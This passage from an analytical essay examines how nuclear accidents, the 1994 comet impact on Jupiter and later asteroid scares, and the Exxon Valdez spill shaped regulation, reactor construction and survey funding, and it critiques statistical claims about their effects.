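| Low | 0.1 | 2,000 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 20,000 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| High | 10 | 200,000 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

High confidence in the Rasmussen study's estimate of meltdown risk would have been hard to defend before Three Mile Island. In 1978 an outside panel found that the study greatly understated the uncertainty in its results, and in January 1979, two months before the accident, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. A reasonable person could therefore have concluded that meltdowns were two to nine times as likely as the study implied.

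Half of the reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, but people nearby received only a trivial dose of radiation. The accident should have raised estimates of the chance of a meltdown. It should also have slightly lowered estimates of the chance that a meltdown would kill people nearby, but not by much, because it was only one case.

Counting meltdowns is a poor way to learn early because they are so rare. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* uses 216 past events, ranked by their cost in dollars, more than three times as many as studies that rely on the official international severity scale. A regulator could go further and count stuck valves, which would have given the NRC nine events to learn from before Three Mile Island instead of none.

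Public alarm faded much faster than the formula would justify. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* follows a series of Harris polls in which supporters of building more plants led opponents by 26 percentage points before the accident and by 1 point shortly after it. The lead recovered to 19 points by August, fell again when the Kemeny Commission reported, and stood at 12 in January 1980. No new evidence about reactors explains the August recovery, which came after the accident had left the headlines.

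Some of the alarm lasted, however. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who wanted nuclear operations cut back until stricter rules were in place rose from 40 per cent in 1976 to 66 per cent after Three Mile Island, fell to 55 per cent by 1980, and was back at 66 per cent just after Chernobyl. Support for building more plants fell from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent after Three Mile Island and 34 per cent after Chernobyl (Ramana, 2011). These figures seem to fit the version of the threshold model in which pressure fades but some of it remains until the next shock.

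### A market already in decline

Reactor orders in the United States fell sharply before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. American utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973 and two in 1978, and they eventually cancelled every reactor ordered from 1974 onward. According to Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, 40 per cent of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. DIW Berlin, a German economic research institute, dates the worldwide fall in new plants from 1975. Many people still believe that the accident ended the construction of nuclear plants in the United States. Koomey, in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, collects examples of this "received wisdom" from the *New York Times Magazine* and the *Los Angeles Times*.

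According to Csereklyei, American demand for large power stations had grown by 6 or 7 per cent a year in the 1960s, but the oil crisis of 1973 ended that growth and left utilities with more capacity than they needed. Inflation made long building projects more expensive. Utilities had also chosen many different reactor designs, and each needed its own licensing process, with separate federal and state reviews. Some plants ended up costing ten times their original budget.

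In the early 1980s, utilities were abandoning nuclear plants after spending large sums on them. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) pictured one on the cover of its report on the future of nuclear power. The plant's owners in Washington State had spent $2.1 billion and completed 60 per cent of construction before they stopped work indefinitely.

These facts show that the accident was not the sole cause of the decline, but its effect could still have been large. The other 60 per cent of cancellations came afterwards. The accident also made nuclear plants more expensive, because new rules and local opposition delayed those already under construction. For a utility that has borrowed $1 billion for a half-built reactor, a year's delay adds $40 million in interest at 4 per cent, but $150 million at 15 per cent, which is closer to what American utilities were paying in 1981. The same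 safety rule would have done much less damage to the industry in 1965, when interest rates were lower. Because the accident and high interest rates made each other's effects worse, there may be no correct way to say how much of the decline each caused.

### Chernobyl and the two conventions

Specialists had warnings before Chernobyl too. Soviet engineers had known since 1983 that inserting the control rods in this type of reactor could briefly increase its power instead of reducing it as intended, but nobody corrected the flaw. A similar accident had allegedly happened near Leningrad in 1975, and the authorities kept it from the operators of other plants.

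On April 26, 1986, the crew of Chernobyl's fourth reactor, in Soviet Ukraine, ran a test to see whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. They broke regulations by withdrawing nearly all the control rods to keep the reactor running. Power surged, and the emergency shutdown probably made the surge worse. Explosions blew the lid off the reactor, and the graphite inside burned for ten days. The designers had left out a full concrete containment building because it would have doubled the cost. More than 300,000 people eventually had to leave their homes, and Csereklyei attributes up to 4,000 cases of thyroid cancer to the accident.

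Fallout from Chernobyl reached other countries before news of the accident did. On April 28, workers at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away, found radioactive contamination that had not come from their own reactors. The Soviet government acknowledged the accident only after Sweden asked questions, and no general treaty had required it to disclose it.

On September 26, 1986, five months after the explosion, member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions to fill that gap. The first, on early notification, applies when an accident releases radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could affect safety in another country. The government concerned must at once tell the countries at risk what happened, where and when. Under the second, on assistance, a country can ask others for help, and they must quickly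 decide and tell it what they can offer.

The two conventions let each government judge whether a release is serious enough to report, and they make reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon voluntary. They do not require any country to provide help. Neither sets safety standards for reactors, lets foreign inspectors in, or makes a government pay for damage abroad. A treaty on reactor safety followed only in 1994. It requires governments to report to one another on their safety measures but has no penalties.

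Kingdon's scheme explains why governments agreed on the 1986 conventions so quickly and why the conventions required so little. The IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on mutual assistance in 1984 and on information exchange in 1985, so its experts could draft the conventions within weeks. The Soviet Union was already an IAEA member, so it did not have to join a forum run by its rivals. Promising to notify neighbouring countries of an accident was also easy. Common safety standards would have meant closing or rebuilding reactors, and governments had no agreed proposal for that in 1986. Three Mile Island had led to no treaty because its effects stayed within the United States and American regulators could deal with them.

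Nuclear plant operators also responded to Chernobyl by founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in 1989. Its members examine one another's plants, including those in the former Soviet bloc. The operators modelled WANO on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American companies had created after Three Mile Island, so they had a proposal ready when Chernobyl happened.

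Countries reacted in very different ways. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Italy closed all four of its plants. Finland dropped its plans for a new reactor and did not start building one until 2005. France, Japan and South Korea continued their nuclear programs. Csereklyei checked whether the effect lasted longer in countries whose capitals were nearer to Chernobyl and found no clear pattern.

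Swedes voted in 1980 to phase out nuclear power, and the government set 2010 as the date. Daniel Nohrstedt concluded that there would have been no referendum without Three Mile Island, an accident on another continent that did Sweden no harm. When fallout from Chernobyl reached Sweden in 1986, the governing party did not speed up the phase-out, despite immense public pressure. Nohrstedt attributes both responses to party interest. In 1979, with an election months away, a referendum let divided parties keep the subject out of the campaign. In 1986, the government had little to gain from a change. About two-thirds of the plants were still running at the end of 2010.

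### Testing the 72 and 90 per cent figures

Some writers put the effect of the accidents much higher than the history of orders suggests. *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), an article on AI policy from the Washington think tank CNAS, associates Three Mile Island with a 72 per cent fall in reactor construction worldwide and reports that countries were more than 90 per cent less likely to build reactors after Chernobyl. The article, which Just Security published in full, credits the first figure to "statistical analysis" and names no study for either figure.

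The CNAS figures probably come from *Splitting Atoms*, by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann (2011). Fuhrmann analysed 123 countries between 1965 and 2000 and found that major accidents substantially reduced the probability that a country would build a reactor, especially if the country was a democracy or had not invested in nuclear power before. He used a logit model, which estimates the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, so a country that starts six reactors in a year counts the same as a country that starts one. If the 72 per cent comes from this model, CNAS has misdescribed it, because a 72 per cent fall in the chance of building is not a 72 per cent fall in the amount built.

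A larger problem is that any lasting change that began at about the same time as an accident looks like an effect of the accident if the model omits it. The model compares the years before each accident with the years after it, allowing for other influences. Fuhrmann's variables cover economic development, energy security, energy production capacity, nuclear weapons, international norms and the supply of nuclear technology. Neither Fuhrmann nor Csereklyei lists interest rates or construction costs.

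Several other changes occurred around the time of the two accidents. In 1979, real interest rates began a long rise and the second oil crisis started. The price of oil had just collapsed when the Chernobyl accident happened in 1986, and France, which already got about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors, had little use for more. A few years later the Soviet bloc broke up and its energy consumption fell steeply. By then, few countries without nuclear power had both fast-growing demand for electricity and the means to build a first plant.

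Csereklyei's study measures how much nuclear capacity 31 countries began to build each year from 1965 to 2009, controlling for each country's energy use and construction in the previous year. Three Mile Island had no detectable effect on new construction worldwide, while Chernobyl had a large one.

Csereklyei estimates the effect of Chernobyl on new nuclear construction per year at −0.82 on a logarithmic scale, which means 56 per cent less construction after the accident (since e^−0.82 is about 0.44). The reduction is 42 per cent in a version that allows for a general downward trend. Csereklyei misreads the −0.82 as meaning that there would have been 82 per cent more new construction per year if the accident had not happened.

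Even the corrected percentages are unreliable, because their size depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. Most countries started no reactors in most years, and zero has no logarithm, so Csereklyei added one megawatt to every figure. Going from zero to a 1,000-megawatt reactor then raises the logarithm by 6.9. If she had worked in gigawatts and added one gigawatt, the same reactor would raise it by 0.7. Only the direction of the effect deserves much trust.

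The method for deciding how long each accident mattered is more problematic. For every country, Csereklyei ran 30,504 regressions with different durations and kept the one that fitted best. In the selected regressions, Three Mile Island led to large increases in Czech and Swedish construction, and a minor Swiss accident in 1969 had a lasting effect on China. Csereklyei calls some of these results "highly questionable". They suggest that the procedure was partly fitting noise.

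The study gives little reason to reject the economic explanation of the American decline. When Csereklyei included interest rates and inflation for the United States, neither had a significant effect, and Three Mile Island still had a very strong one. But the test could hardly have produced another result, because no American reactor construction began between 1979 and 2009. A variable that switches on in 1979 and stays on therefore matches the data almost perfectly, whatever the real cause. The model also compares construction with interest rates in the same year, although utilities decide to build years ahead. And the data omit plants that utilities abandoned during construction after the accident, which are among the best evidence about costs.

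Simpler counts, such as the number of reactors opened, can also mislead because reactors take years to build. The Guardian's *Has the Chernobyl disaster affected the number of nuclear plants built?* (2016) compares 409 reactors that opened in the 32 years before Chernobyl with 194 in the three decades after it. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* reports that the number coming online fell from about 20 a year before the accident to four a year five years later, but openings in 1991 depended largely on decisions made before 1986.

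Counting reactors under construction has the same defect. That number peaked at 234 in 1979, according to the consultancy Korn Ferry (2025). This measure would therefore place the industry's turning point in the year of Three Mile Island, although new projects had been declining since the mid-1970s.

Visualizing Energy's *Global nuclear reactor construction starts and duration, 1949-2023* uses construction starts, which follow decisions more closely. Starts averaged about 19 a year from the mid-1960s to the early 1980s and stayed in the low single digits throughout the 1990s. Visualizing Energy attributes the fall to Chernobyl, rising costs, regulation, disputes over waste, and cheaper solar and wind power. But solar and wind were still expensive in the 1990s, so they cannot explain much of the fall.

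It would be better to compare individual plants. In *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics*, Cooper assembled data on 251 planned American reactors and two dozen variables that might explain why utilities finished some and cancelled others. Plants that faced the same interest rates and national mood differed in how much had been built and spent, and those differences can help separate the causes of cancellation.

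The 72 per cent figure is not a sound estimate of Three Mile Island's effect on reactor construction worldwide. The accident probably had little effect outside the United States, except in Sweden and perhaps Finland. Inside the United States, it helped end projects that were already in trouble. Chernobyl very likely reduced construction, above all in Europe and the Soviet Union, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much.

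### Fukushima and the revival

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami knocked out the emergency generators at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Only Chernobyl shares the accident's severity rating of level 7, the highest, although Fukushima released less than a third as much radioactive material. This time IAEA members adopted only a voluntary action plan. Most of the contamination stayed in or near Japan, and the notification treaty already existed.

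Germany, which had extended the lives of its reactors a few months before the Fukushima accident, shut 8 of its 17 within months of it and set 2022 as the deadline for the rest. Worldwide, however, the number of reactors proposed, planned or under construction rose from 547 before the accident to 558 a year after it, according to *In the Shadow of Tomioka*. Proposals are easy to make, so that total reflects intentions more than construction. But the increase is consistent with Fuhrmann's finding that countries with existing nuclear industries tended to carry on after earlier accidents. Six weeks after the tsunami, *Nuclear Inertia* (Fuhrmann 2011) warned that it might be premature to expect a substantial worldwide decline.

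Most of the political effects of all three accidents have since faded. More than thirty countries have pledged to work towards tripling the world's nuclear capacity by 2050. In 2025 Sweden passed a law to subsidise new reactors, and Belgium repealed the 2003 law that required it to close its existing ones. Italy's government has proposed a return to nuclear power. In January 2026, Tokyo Electric, the company that ran Fukushima Daiichi, restarted a reactor at another of its plants. Germany, however, kept to its decision to phase out nuclear power and closed its last three reactors in April 2023.

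The Bayesian formula would justify some relaxation. An American observer with low confidence in the Reactor Safety Study should have put the risk at 4.4 meltdowns per 10,000 reactor-years in 1979. After roughly 4,500 more American reactor-years without a meltdown, the estimate would be about 1.6 per 10,000. But demand explains the timing of the political change better than the safety record does, because that evidence accumulated steadily, while the politics changed mostly after 2021, when gas prices soared in Europe and technology companies began looking for large amounts of electricity for data centres.

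Market conditions shaped the fate of Three Mile Island's undamaged first reactor, which restarted in 1985 and supplied more than 800,000 homes. Physics Today notes that it closed in September 2019, although its licence ran until 2034. Its owner was losing money on it. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Why Some Nations Choose Nuclear Power* describes how cheap gas had undercut many American reactors. In 2024 the owner agreed to reopen the reactor and sell its electricity to Microsoft for twenty years.

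The institutions set up after the two accidents have outlasted the public's fear of nuclear power. INPO and WANO still inspect plants, and both 1986 conventions are in force. The American safety rules are less secure. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale by November 2026 and to decide on applications for new reactors within eighteen months, as part of a plan to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050.

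## Asteroid surveys before and after the 1994 comet impact on Jupiter

The comet that struck Jupiter in July 1994 makes it easier to separate the effect of fright from the effect of new evidence than Three Mile Island or Chernobyl does. Those accidents frightened people, but engineers also learned new things about reactors from them. The comet harmed nobody, and astronomers learned little from it about how often large objects hit Earth, so a government that began looking for dangerous asteroids because of it was reacting mostly to a vivid demonstration.

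### What astronomers learned from Jupiter

The astronomers Carolyn and Eugene Shoemaker and David Levy discovered the comet, Shoemaker–Levy 9, in March 1993. Jupiter's gravity had already torn it apart, and within two months astronomers had calculated that the pieces would hit the planet. About twenty fragments hit in July 1994, while astronomers around the world watched through telescopes. Some of the fragments left dark clouds as large as Earth.

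Astronomers have two other ways to estimate how often such impacts happen on Earth. According to the NASA astronomer David Morrison, they can work backwards from the craters on the Moon or count the asteroids whose orbits come near Earth's. An impact on Jupiter adds nothing to either count. In the Bayesian formula, it counts as neither an accident nor a year of exposure for Earth.

Published estimates of how often large objects hit Earth changed little between 1992 and 2003. In *Chapter 1* of a 1992 report, a NASA panel estimated between one and several impacts per million years by objects more than a kilometre wide. The planetary scientist Clark Chapman's 1998 testimony to Congress, *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids*, gave a figure of one every few hundred thousand years for an asteroid about a mile wide. In 2003, a NASA team estimated one impact every half a million years.

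The case for asteroid surveys rested on estimates of risk that did not depend on the Jupiter impacts. Suppose that an object large enough to kill a quarter of humanity hits Earth once in 500,000 years. Each person's risk of dying this way is then 1 in 2 million per year, or about 1 in 27,000 over a 75-year life. In early 1994, months before the Jupiter impacts, Chapman and Morrison published a more careful estimate in *Nature*. They put the lifetime risk for Americans at 1 in 20,000, the same as their estimate for dying in an airliner crash.

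Researchers used the 1994 impacts to model what a large collision does to an atmosphere, and *Nature* readers who had doubted that a comet could darken a whole planet's sky now had pictures of something similar. Astronomers still use the comet to estimate how often Jupiter is struck, as in *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. III* (2026). A second collision, in July 2009, received far less public attention, but *The impact of a large object with Jupiter in July 2009* (2010) concluded that such events might be five to ten times more frequent than previously thought.

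Shoemaker–Levy 9 only partly fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It revealed possible harm, and officials and the public watched it at the same time. But it threatened no particular place or group on Earth, and astronomers knew the date more than a year ahead, which gave anyone with a proposal time to prepare.

### The first request and the first plan

Some astronomers understood the hazard of asteroid impacts long before anyone acted on it. In 1941, Fletcher Watson published an estimate of how often asteroids hit Earth, based on the first three that astronomers had seen approach it. Few scientists took much interest until 1980, when Luis Alvarez and his colleagues proposed that an impact had wiped out the dinosaurs. NASA held a workshop on the danger in 1981 but did not start a systematic survey.

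In March 1989 the asteroid 1989 FC passed close to Earth, and astronomers noticed it only afterwards. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, a professional society, responded by recommending more searching to the science committee of the House of Representatives. Morrison also briefed members of Congress that year. In September 1990 the House told NASA to study how to find and deflect such asteroids. The committee reasoned that a collision was extremely unlikely but would have extremely large consequences, so it was "only prudent to assess the nature of the threat".

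Congress had therefore responded within eighteen months to a near miss that hurt nobody, based on an argument about expected harm. But its response was a study, which is one of the cheapest responses a legislature can make.

Morrison chaired the group that wrote the first study, NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey*, in 1992. The group proposed six new telescopes, each with a 2.5-metre mirror. The network would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run, and other countries might pay half. Over two decades it would find more than 90 per cent of the threatening asteroids larger than a kilometre, whereas the existing searches would need more than a century to come close to a complete survey.

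Nobody built the network. Chapman told Congress six years later that "the report was filed, but little was done".

The House science committee held a hearing on the plan in March 1993, the same week the Shoemakers and Levy found their comet. The committee's chairman, George Brown, had trained as a physicist and was the subject's main supporter in Congress. Morrison (1999) reprints his opening remarks in *Death of US Congressman George E. Brown*. Brown expected his colleagues to be sceptical, since none of their constituents had ever died in an asteroid impact, but he thought congressional oversight might push the administration to act.

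### July 1994 and the four years after it

During the week of the impacts, Brown's committee approved an amendment to NASA's authorisation bill. It required the agency to catalogue, as far as practicable, every comet and asteroid more than a kilometre wide whose orbit crosses Earth's, and it set a new ten-year deadline for doing so. Kingdon's scheme easily explains the speed. The committee already had a sympathetic chairman and a two-year-old plan, and the impacts suddenly drew public attention to the subject.

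An authorisation bill sets goals and permits spending, but Congress supplies the money separately, in appropriations bills, and usually starts from what the agency has requested. The amendment also appeared only in the House's version of the bill. NASA nevertheless appointed a committee in August 1994, chaired by Eugene Shoemaker, to draw up a plan.

In mid-1995, the committee's report, *The Near-Earth Objects Survey Workgroup Report* by Shoemaker, Boyarchuk and colleagues, proposed a cheaper survey than the 1992 plan, because better electronic detectors meant it would need fewer and smaller telescopes. The survey would cost $24 million over the first five years and about $3.5 million a year after that. It would find 60 to 70 per cent of the large objects in ten years and more than 90 per cent in fifteen. With help from the Air Force and other countries, it might reach 90 per cent in ten.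 With existing funding of about $1 million a year, NASA would find only a quarter of the large objects in a decade.

NASA sent the report to Congress with a cover letter that, according to Morrison (2000) in *NEO News*, "effectively rejected" its recommendations. By then Brown was no longer chairman, because the Republicans had won the House in November 1994. A year after the impacts, advocates had a House amendment and a costed plan, but no programme to carry it out.

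On March 11, 1998, astronomers announced that 1997 XF11, an asteroid about a kilometre wide, might hit Earth in 2028. Newspapers around the world carried the story. Other astronomers ruled out the collision within a day, and Chapman pointed out that the data needed to do so had been on the internet for more than two months. The film *Deep Impact*, about a comet on course for Earth, opened that May.

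Two weeks later a House subcommittee held a hearing. NASA's summary, *Asteroids* (1998), records that the chairman, Dana Rohrabacher, scolded the agency for failing to fund the search at the level Shoemaker's committee had recommended. He complained that NASA could find $50 million for the vice-president's project to send home pictures of Earth. Another member, Ralph Hall, asked whether a calamity had to happen before anyone took the subject seriously. Carl Pilcher of NASA replied that the agency had doubled its search budget to $3 million a year and was committed to finding 90 per cent of the kilometre-sized objects within ten years.

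Many accounts attribute this commitment directly to the comet. The magazine *Astronomy* (2025) calls the impacts "a wake-up call for Congress and NASA". *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, by Rob Landis and his NASA colleagues Johnson and Fast, more cautiously credits the comet with "significant impetus that eventually led" to the agency's search programme.

NASA adopted the survey goal four years after the impacts, following one rejection, a false alarm and at least one Hollywood film. The comet's clearest effect on policy was the ten-year deadline. Morrison traces it to the House request made in the week of the impacts, although *Twenty Years of Tracking Near-Earth Objects* (2018), from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the office that calculates the orbits for NASA, attributes the goal to a request from Congress in 1998. Without the comet, NASA would probably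 still have started a survey around the end of the decade, because the Spaceguard report was already written and several scientists were pressing for one, but the survey might not have had a deadline.

### How NASA met the first goal cheaply

NASA refused to build new telescopes. Chapman objected in *Response to Congress for an NEO Action Plan* (1998), arguing that the survey needed either a new two-metre telescope or about six existing Air Force telescopes. He doubted that upgrades to the four American searches already under way would be enough.

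The surveys came close to their goal, largely because of military research. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory ran a search called LINEAR in New Mexico, using detectors developed from work for the Air Force. LINEAR found 132 of the 182 large near-Earth asteroids that astronomers discovered between January 1998 and June 2000.

The target also became easier to meet because the estimated number of large asteroids fell. In May 1998 astronomers knew of about 245 and thought there were 2,000, so they had found 12 per cent. Two years later they knew of 410 and estimated the total at about 900, which raised the share found to 46 per cent. Under the old estimate it would have been 21 per cent.

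Even so, Alan Harris, who had served on Shoemaker's committee, calculated in 2000 that the survey would not reach 90 per cent until about 2015. Landis and colleagues report that NASA reached it at the end of 2010, more than two years after the ten-year deadline. NASA had spent $3 million to $5 million a year since 1998, roughly $50 million in all. The 1992 plan would have cost about twice as much over its first decade.

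Judged by its results, this was a good policy. It removed most of the uncertainty about the most dangerous asteroids at a price close to what Shoemaker's committee had estimated. The delay was risky, and it did no harm only because none of those still undiscovered happened to hit Earth in the meantime.

### The 2005 mandate

Asteroids smaller than a kilometre cannot ruin the global climate, but they can destroy a city or a region, and there are far more of them. NASA did not want to search for them. In October 2002 Edward Weiler, the agency's head of space science, told a House subcommittee that a wider survey would be premature. He added that NASA should not take part in a survey using ground-based telescopes, because the agency's main work was space missions.

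NASA set up a team to study the question. SpaceRef reports that it did so because the first survey was progressing well, not because of a new scare. The team's cost-benefit study appeared in 2003. Rohrabacher introduced a survey bill in June 2004 and again in March 2005, and named it after Brown, who had died in 1999.

The House Committee on Science's *George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act* (2005), a report on the second bill, describes a survey of objects at least 100 metres wide and an authorization of $20 million a year for two years. The version that Congress passed that December, as part of a larger NASA act, raised the minimum size to 140 metres and required NASA to find 90 per cent of these objects by 2020. It provided no funding for the survey, and NASA continued to spend about $4 million a year. A National Academies committee concluded in 2010 that this was not enough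 to meet the mandate.

### Where the money came from

In *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew by More Than 4000%*, Casey Dreier (2023) of the Planetary Society, a group that campaigns for space exploration, tries to explain why American spending on planetary defence eventually grew. This spending covers both finding dangerous objects and learning to deflect them. It rose from $3.3 million in 2008 to $137.8 million in 2023, or about 42-fold. Dreier gives the growth as 4,175 per cent, but that is the ratio of the two figures, and the increase is 4,076 per cent. After inflation, the budget grew about 30-fold.

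The yearly figures below come from an earlier version of the analysis, *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019). A US fiscal year begins in October of the previous calendar year.

| Fiscal year | Requested ($ million) | Received ($ million) | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.7 | 3.7 | |
| 2010 | 3.8 | 5.8 | |
| 2011 | 20.8 | 7.8 | White House plans to send astronauts to an asteroid |
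| 2012 | 20.4 | 20.4 | |
| 2013 | 20.5 | 20.5 | Chelyabinsk explosion, February 2013 |
| 2014 | 40.5 | 40.5 | NASA proposes to move an asteroid near the Moon |
| 2016 | 50 | 50 | |
| 2017 | 50 | 60 | Congress adds money for a deflection test |
| 2018 | 50 | 76 | |
| 2019 | 150 | 157 | NASA formally proposes the deflection test |

Dreier argues that the search grew when it helped with something NASA or Congress already wanted. In early 2010 the Obama administration cancelled a plan to return astronauts to the Moon and turned towards other destinations, including an asteroid. NASA then had a practical reason to look for asteroids that people could visit, and it gave that reason when it requested a fivefold increase in funding for the search. The next doubling came with the Asteroid Redirect Mission, a plan to tow a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon. NASA told Congress that the search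 would help it choose the asteroid.

Much of the growth in the planetary defence budget after that was due to jobs. The Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) was a plan to crash a spacecraft into a small asteroid and measure how far its orbit shifted. The Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, which would manage the mission, was finishing another spacecraft and had no planetary mission of its own to follow it. Congress began funding DART before NASA had formally proposed it. Between 2016 and 2019 the yearly planetary defence budget rose by $107 million, and DART accounted for about $92 million of the increase. The spacecraft hit its target in September 2022 and shortened the asteroid's orbit by about half an hour.

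In The Planetary Society's *How Planetary Defense Grew More Than 4000% in 15 Years*, Dreier sums up the history on two slides: "External events drive policy" and "Internal events drive funding".

The claim about funding is well supported. NASA's stated reasons don't prove it, because an agency will offer whatever argument it expects to work. The 2011 request also cited the National Academies committee's report, published just before it, but experts had made much the same case in 1992 and 1995 without getting the money. The Space Review's *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (2022), a review of NASA's own history of the subject, also attributes the increase to the change in exploration policy, not to any new recognition of the threat.

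A later episode also supports Dreier. By 2022 NASA's plans for astronauts had moved back to the Moon, so the asteroid search no longer helped with anything besides the danger of an impact. That danger had not changed, but the agency sharply cut its request for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope designed to find the remaining asteroids, and the cut delayed the launch by at least two years.

The claim about policy is less secure. Dreier pairs each major decision with an event shortly before it, and for two of them the evidence goes beyond timing. The engineers who lobbied the House in 1990 were responding to 1989 FC, and the 1994 amendment passed while fragments were still hitting Jupiter. For the 2005 mandate, Dreier's event is Apophis, an asteroid that in December 2004 briefly seemed to have a 2.7 per cent chance of striking Earth in 2029. But Rohrabacher had introduced his first bill on June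 9 of that year, ten days before Apophis was discovered, so the scare did not inspire the bill, though it may have helped it pass.

Dreier's list also leaves out the 2009 impact on Jupiter, which happened about six months before the White House asked for its fivefold funding increase. The budget documents link that increase to human spaceflight, although the timing could easily suggest that the impact was the focusing event behind it.

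Dreier has also taken a more positive view. In The Planetary Society's *The Space Advocate Newsletter, April 2023* (2023), he called planetary defence an example of policy "working as designed", with officials listening to scientists and acting on new information. That is hard to reconcile with his observation in the same newsletter that the arguments had not changed in decades.

### Chelyabinsk

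On February 15, 2013, an asteroid about 20 metres wide that nobody had detected exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. The blast broke windows across the city and injured about 1,500 people. Unlike the comet of 1994, it was a focusing event by any definition, and it seems a natural explanation for NASA's larger budgets.

Spending had already grown sixfold before the explosion, from $3.3 million in 2008 to $20.4 million in 2012. It doubled to $40.5 million afterward, but Dreier notes that the White House had settled that request before the explosion. Congress still had to approve it, and videos of the fireball may have made lawmakers more willing to do so. However, they had also granted the full request for 2012, when there had been no such event.

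About 87 per cent of the funding increase between 2008 and 2023 came after fiscal 2013, so the Chelyabinsk explosion could have had a slower effect even though the increase began before it. NASA created a Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016, and the agency's summary of its official history, *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg, 2022), links the new role to growing concern after Chelyabinsk. The explosion may well have made planetary defence more respectable inside NASA, but DART and the laboratory that wanted to build it better explain the largest single increase.

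### 2024 YR4 and the unfinished survey

In December 2024, astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid roughly 60 metres wide, which is large enough to devastate a city. By February 18, 2025, the estimated chance that it would hit Earth in December 2032 had risen to 3.1 per cent, the highest figure for any asteroid of that size or larger since monitoring began. A week later, the estimate had fallen close to zero.

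In a false alarm, the estimated chance of an impact normally rises before it falls to zero. Suppose that early measurements place an asteroid somewhere along a line 100 Earth-widths long that includes Earth. The chance of a hit is about 1 per cent. If better measurements shorten the line to 33 Earth-widths and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3 per cent. Further measurements shorten the line again and leave Earth outside it, so the chance falls to zero. The asteroid's path stays the same throughout. Newspaper readers saw the danger grow for weeks and then vanish, while specialists expected from the start that it would probably end this way.

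The alarm drew wide attention but brought no obvious change in American survey policy. The asteroid, at 60 metres, was too small for the 2005 mandate, and Congress has not extended the mandate to objects of that size. In May 2025, three months after the alarm, the White House proposed cutting NASA's science budget for 2026 by nearly half. Congress rejected most of that cut in January 2026.

The 2020 deadline for the larger objects has passed. Dreier put the share found at 40 per cent in January 2019, and the White House said in April 2023 that astronomers had catalogued less than half of the objects capable of serious damage. Warning times for small asteroids are still very short. Astronomers had spotted twelve asteroids before they struck Earth by August 2026, according to *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. III*. All were less than 10 metres wide, and warning times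 ranged from about two to twenty hours.

NEO Surveyor should find objects that ground-based telescopes miss, because it will detect their heat and observe from far outside Earth's vicinity. For years it lost NASA's competitions for science missions, where judges compared it with pure research projects, and it went ahead only after planetary defence had its own budget. In October 2026 NASA (2026) was still building it and had just finished the sunshade. Landis and colleagues gave 2027 as the launch date and expected the telescope, working with large ground-based observatories, to complete the survey within ten years of launch. On that schedule NASA would meet the 2005 mandate by about 2037, some seventeen years late.

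## Offshore oil rules after Exxon Valdez and Deepwater Horizon

Congress responded to the Exxon Valdez spill of 1989 with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, a sweeping law on liability and tanker design. The Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 killed eleven people and released at least fifteen times as much oil, but the main law Congress passed afterward, the RESTORE Act of 2012, was about who should receive the fines.

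### Exxon Valdez and a fourteen-year-old bill

On March 24, 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled 11 million gallons (about 260,000 barrels) of crude oil.

Congress had been working on oil spill liability since 1975, when a House committee held its first hearings on a single law to settle who pays after a spill. The committee approved a bill in that Congress and in every later one. Existing law was fragmented and set low limits on liability. Under the Clean Water Act, a tanker owner's liability for clean-up usually stopped at $150 per gross ton, or about $14 million for a ship the size of the Exxon Valdez. In 1986 Congress created a fund to compensate victims but left it unfunded because it had not yet passed a liability law.

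The main dispute was over whether a federal law should replace state liability laws. The House wanted it to, so that the United States could join an international compensation scheme, and shipping and oil companies agreed. Senators from coastal states, especially George Mitchell of Maine, wanted states to remain free to set stricter rules. The dispute had already outlasted another large spill. The Argo Merchant lost 7.7 million gallons of oil off Massachusetts in 1976, but the wind blew most of it out to sea.

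The oil came ashore in Alaska, and Birkland credits public outrage over the visible damage with breaking the deadlock. National Academies' *Oil in the Sea III* (2003) gives much the same account. Moorman and Stone, in *Introducing the Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, also credit three more American spills within 24 hours of one another in June 1989. The states won the argument, and the House approved the final text 360 to 0, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 101st Congress > House > Vote 671*. President George H. W. Bush signed it on August 18, 1990.

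The Oil Pollution Act became law almost seventeen months after the Exxon Valdez spill, even though a bill already existed when the spill happened. Anne Mulkern, a Greenwire reporter who looked back at the law during the 2010 spill, noted that both parties, the industry and environmental groups had all agreed that legislation was needed.

The *Oil Pollution Act of 1990* (U.S. Congress, 1990) took its core, a set of liability limits and a working compensation fund, from earlier bills. It raised the liability limit for large tankers eightfold, to $1,200 per gross ton. Donaldson (1992), in *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, called the law a "dramatic departure" from previous liability rules.

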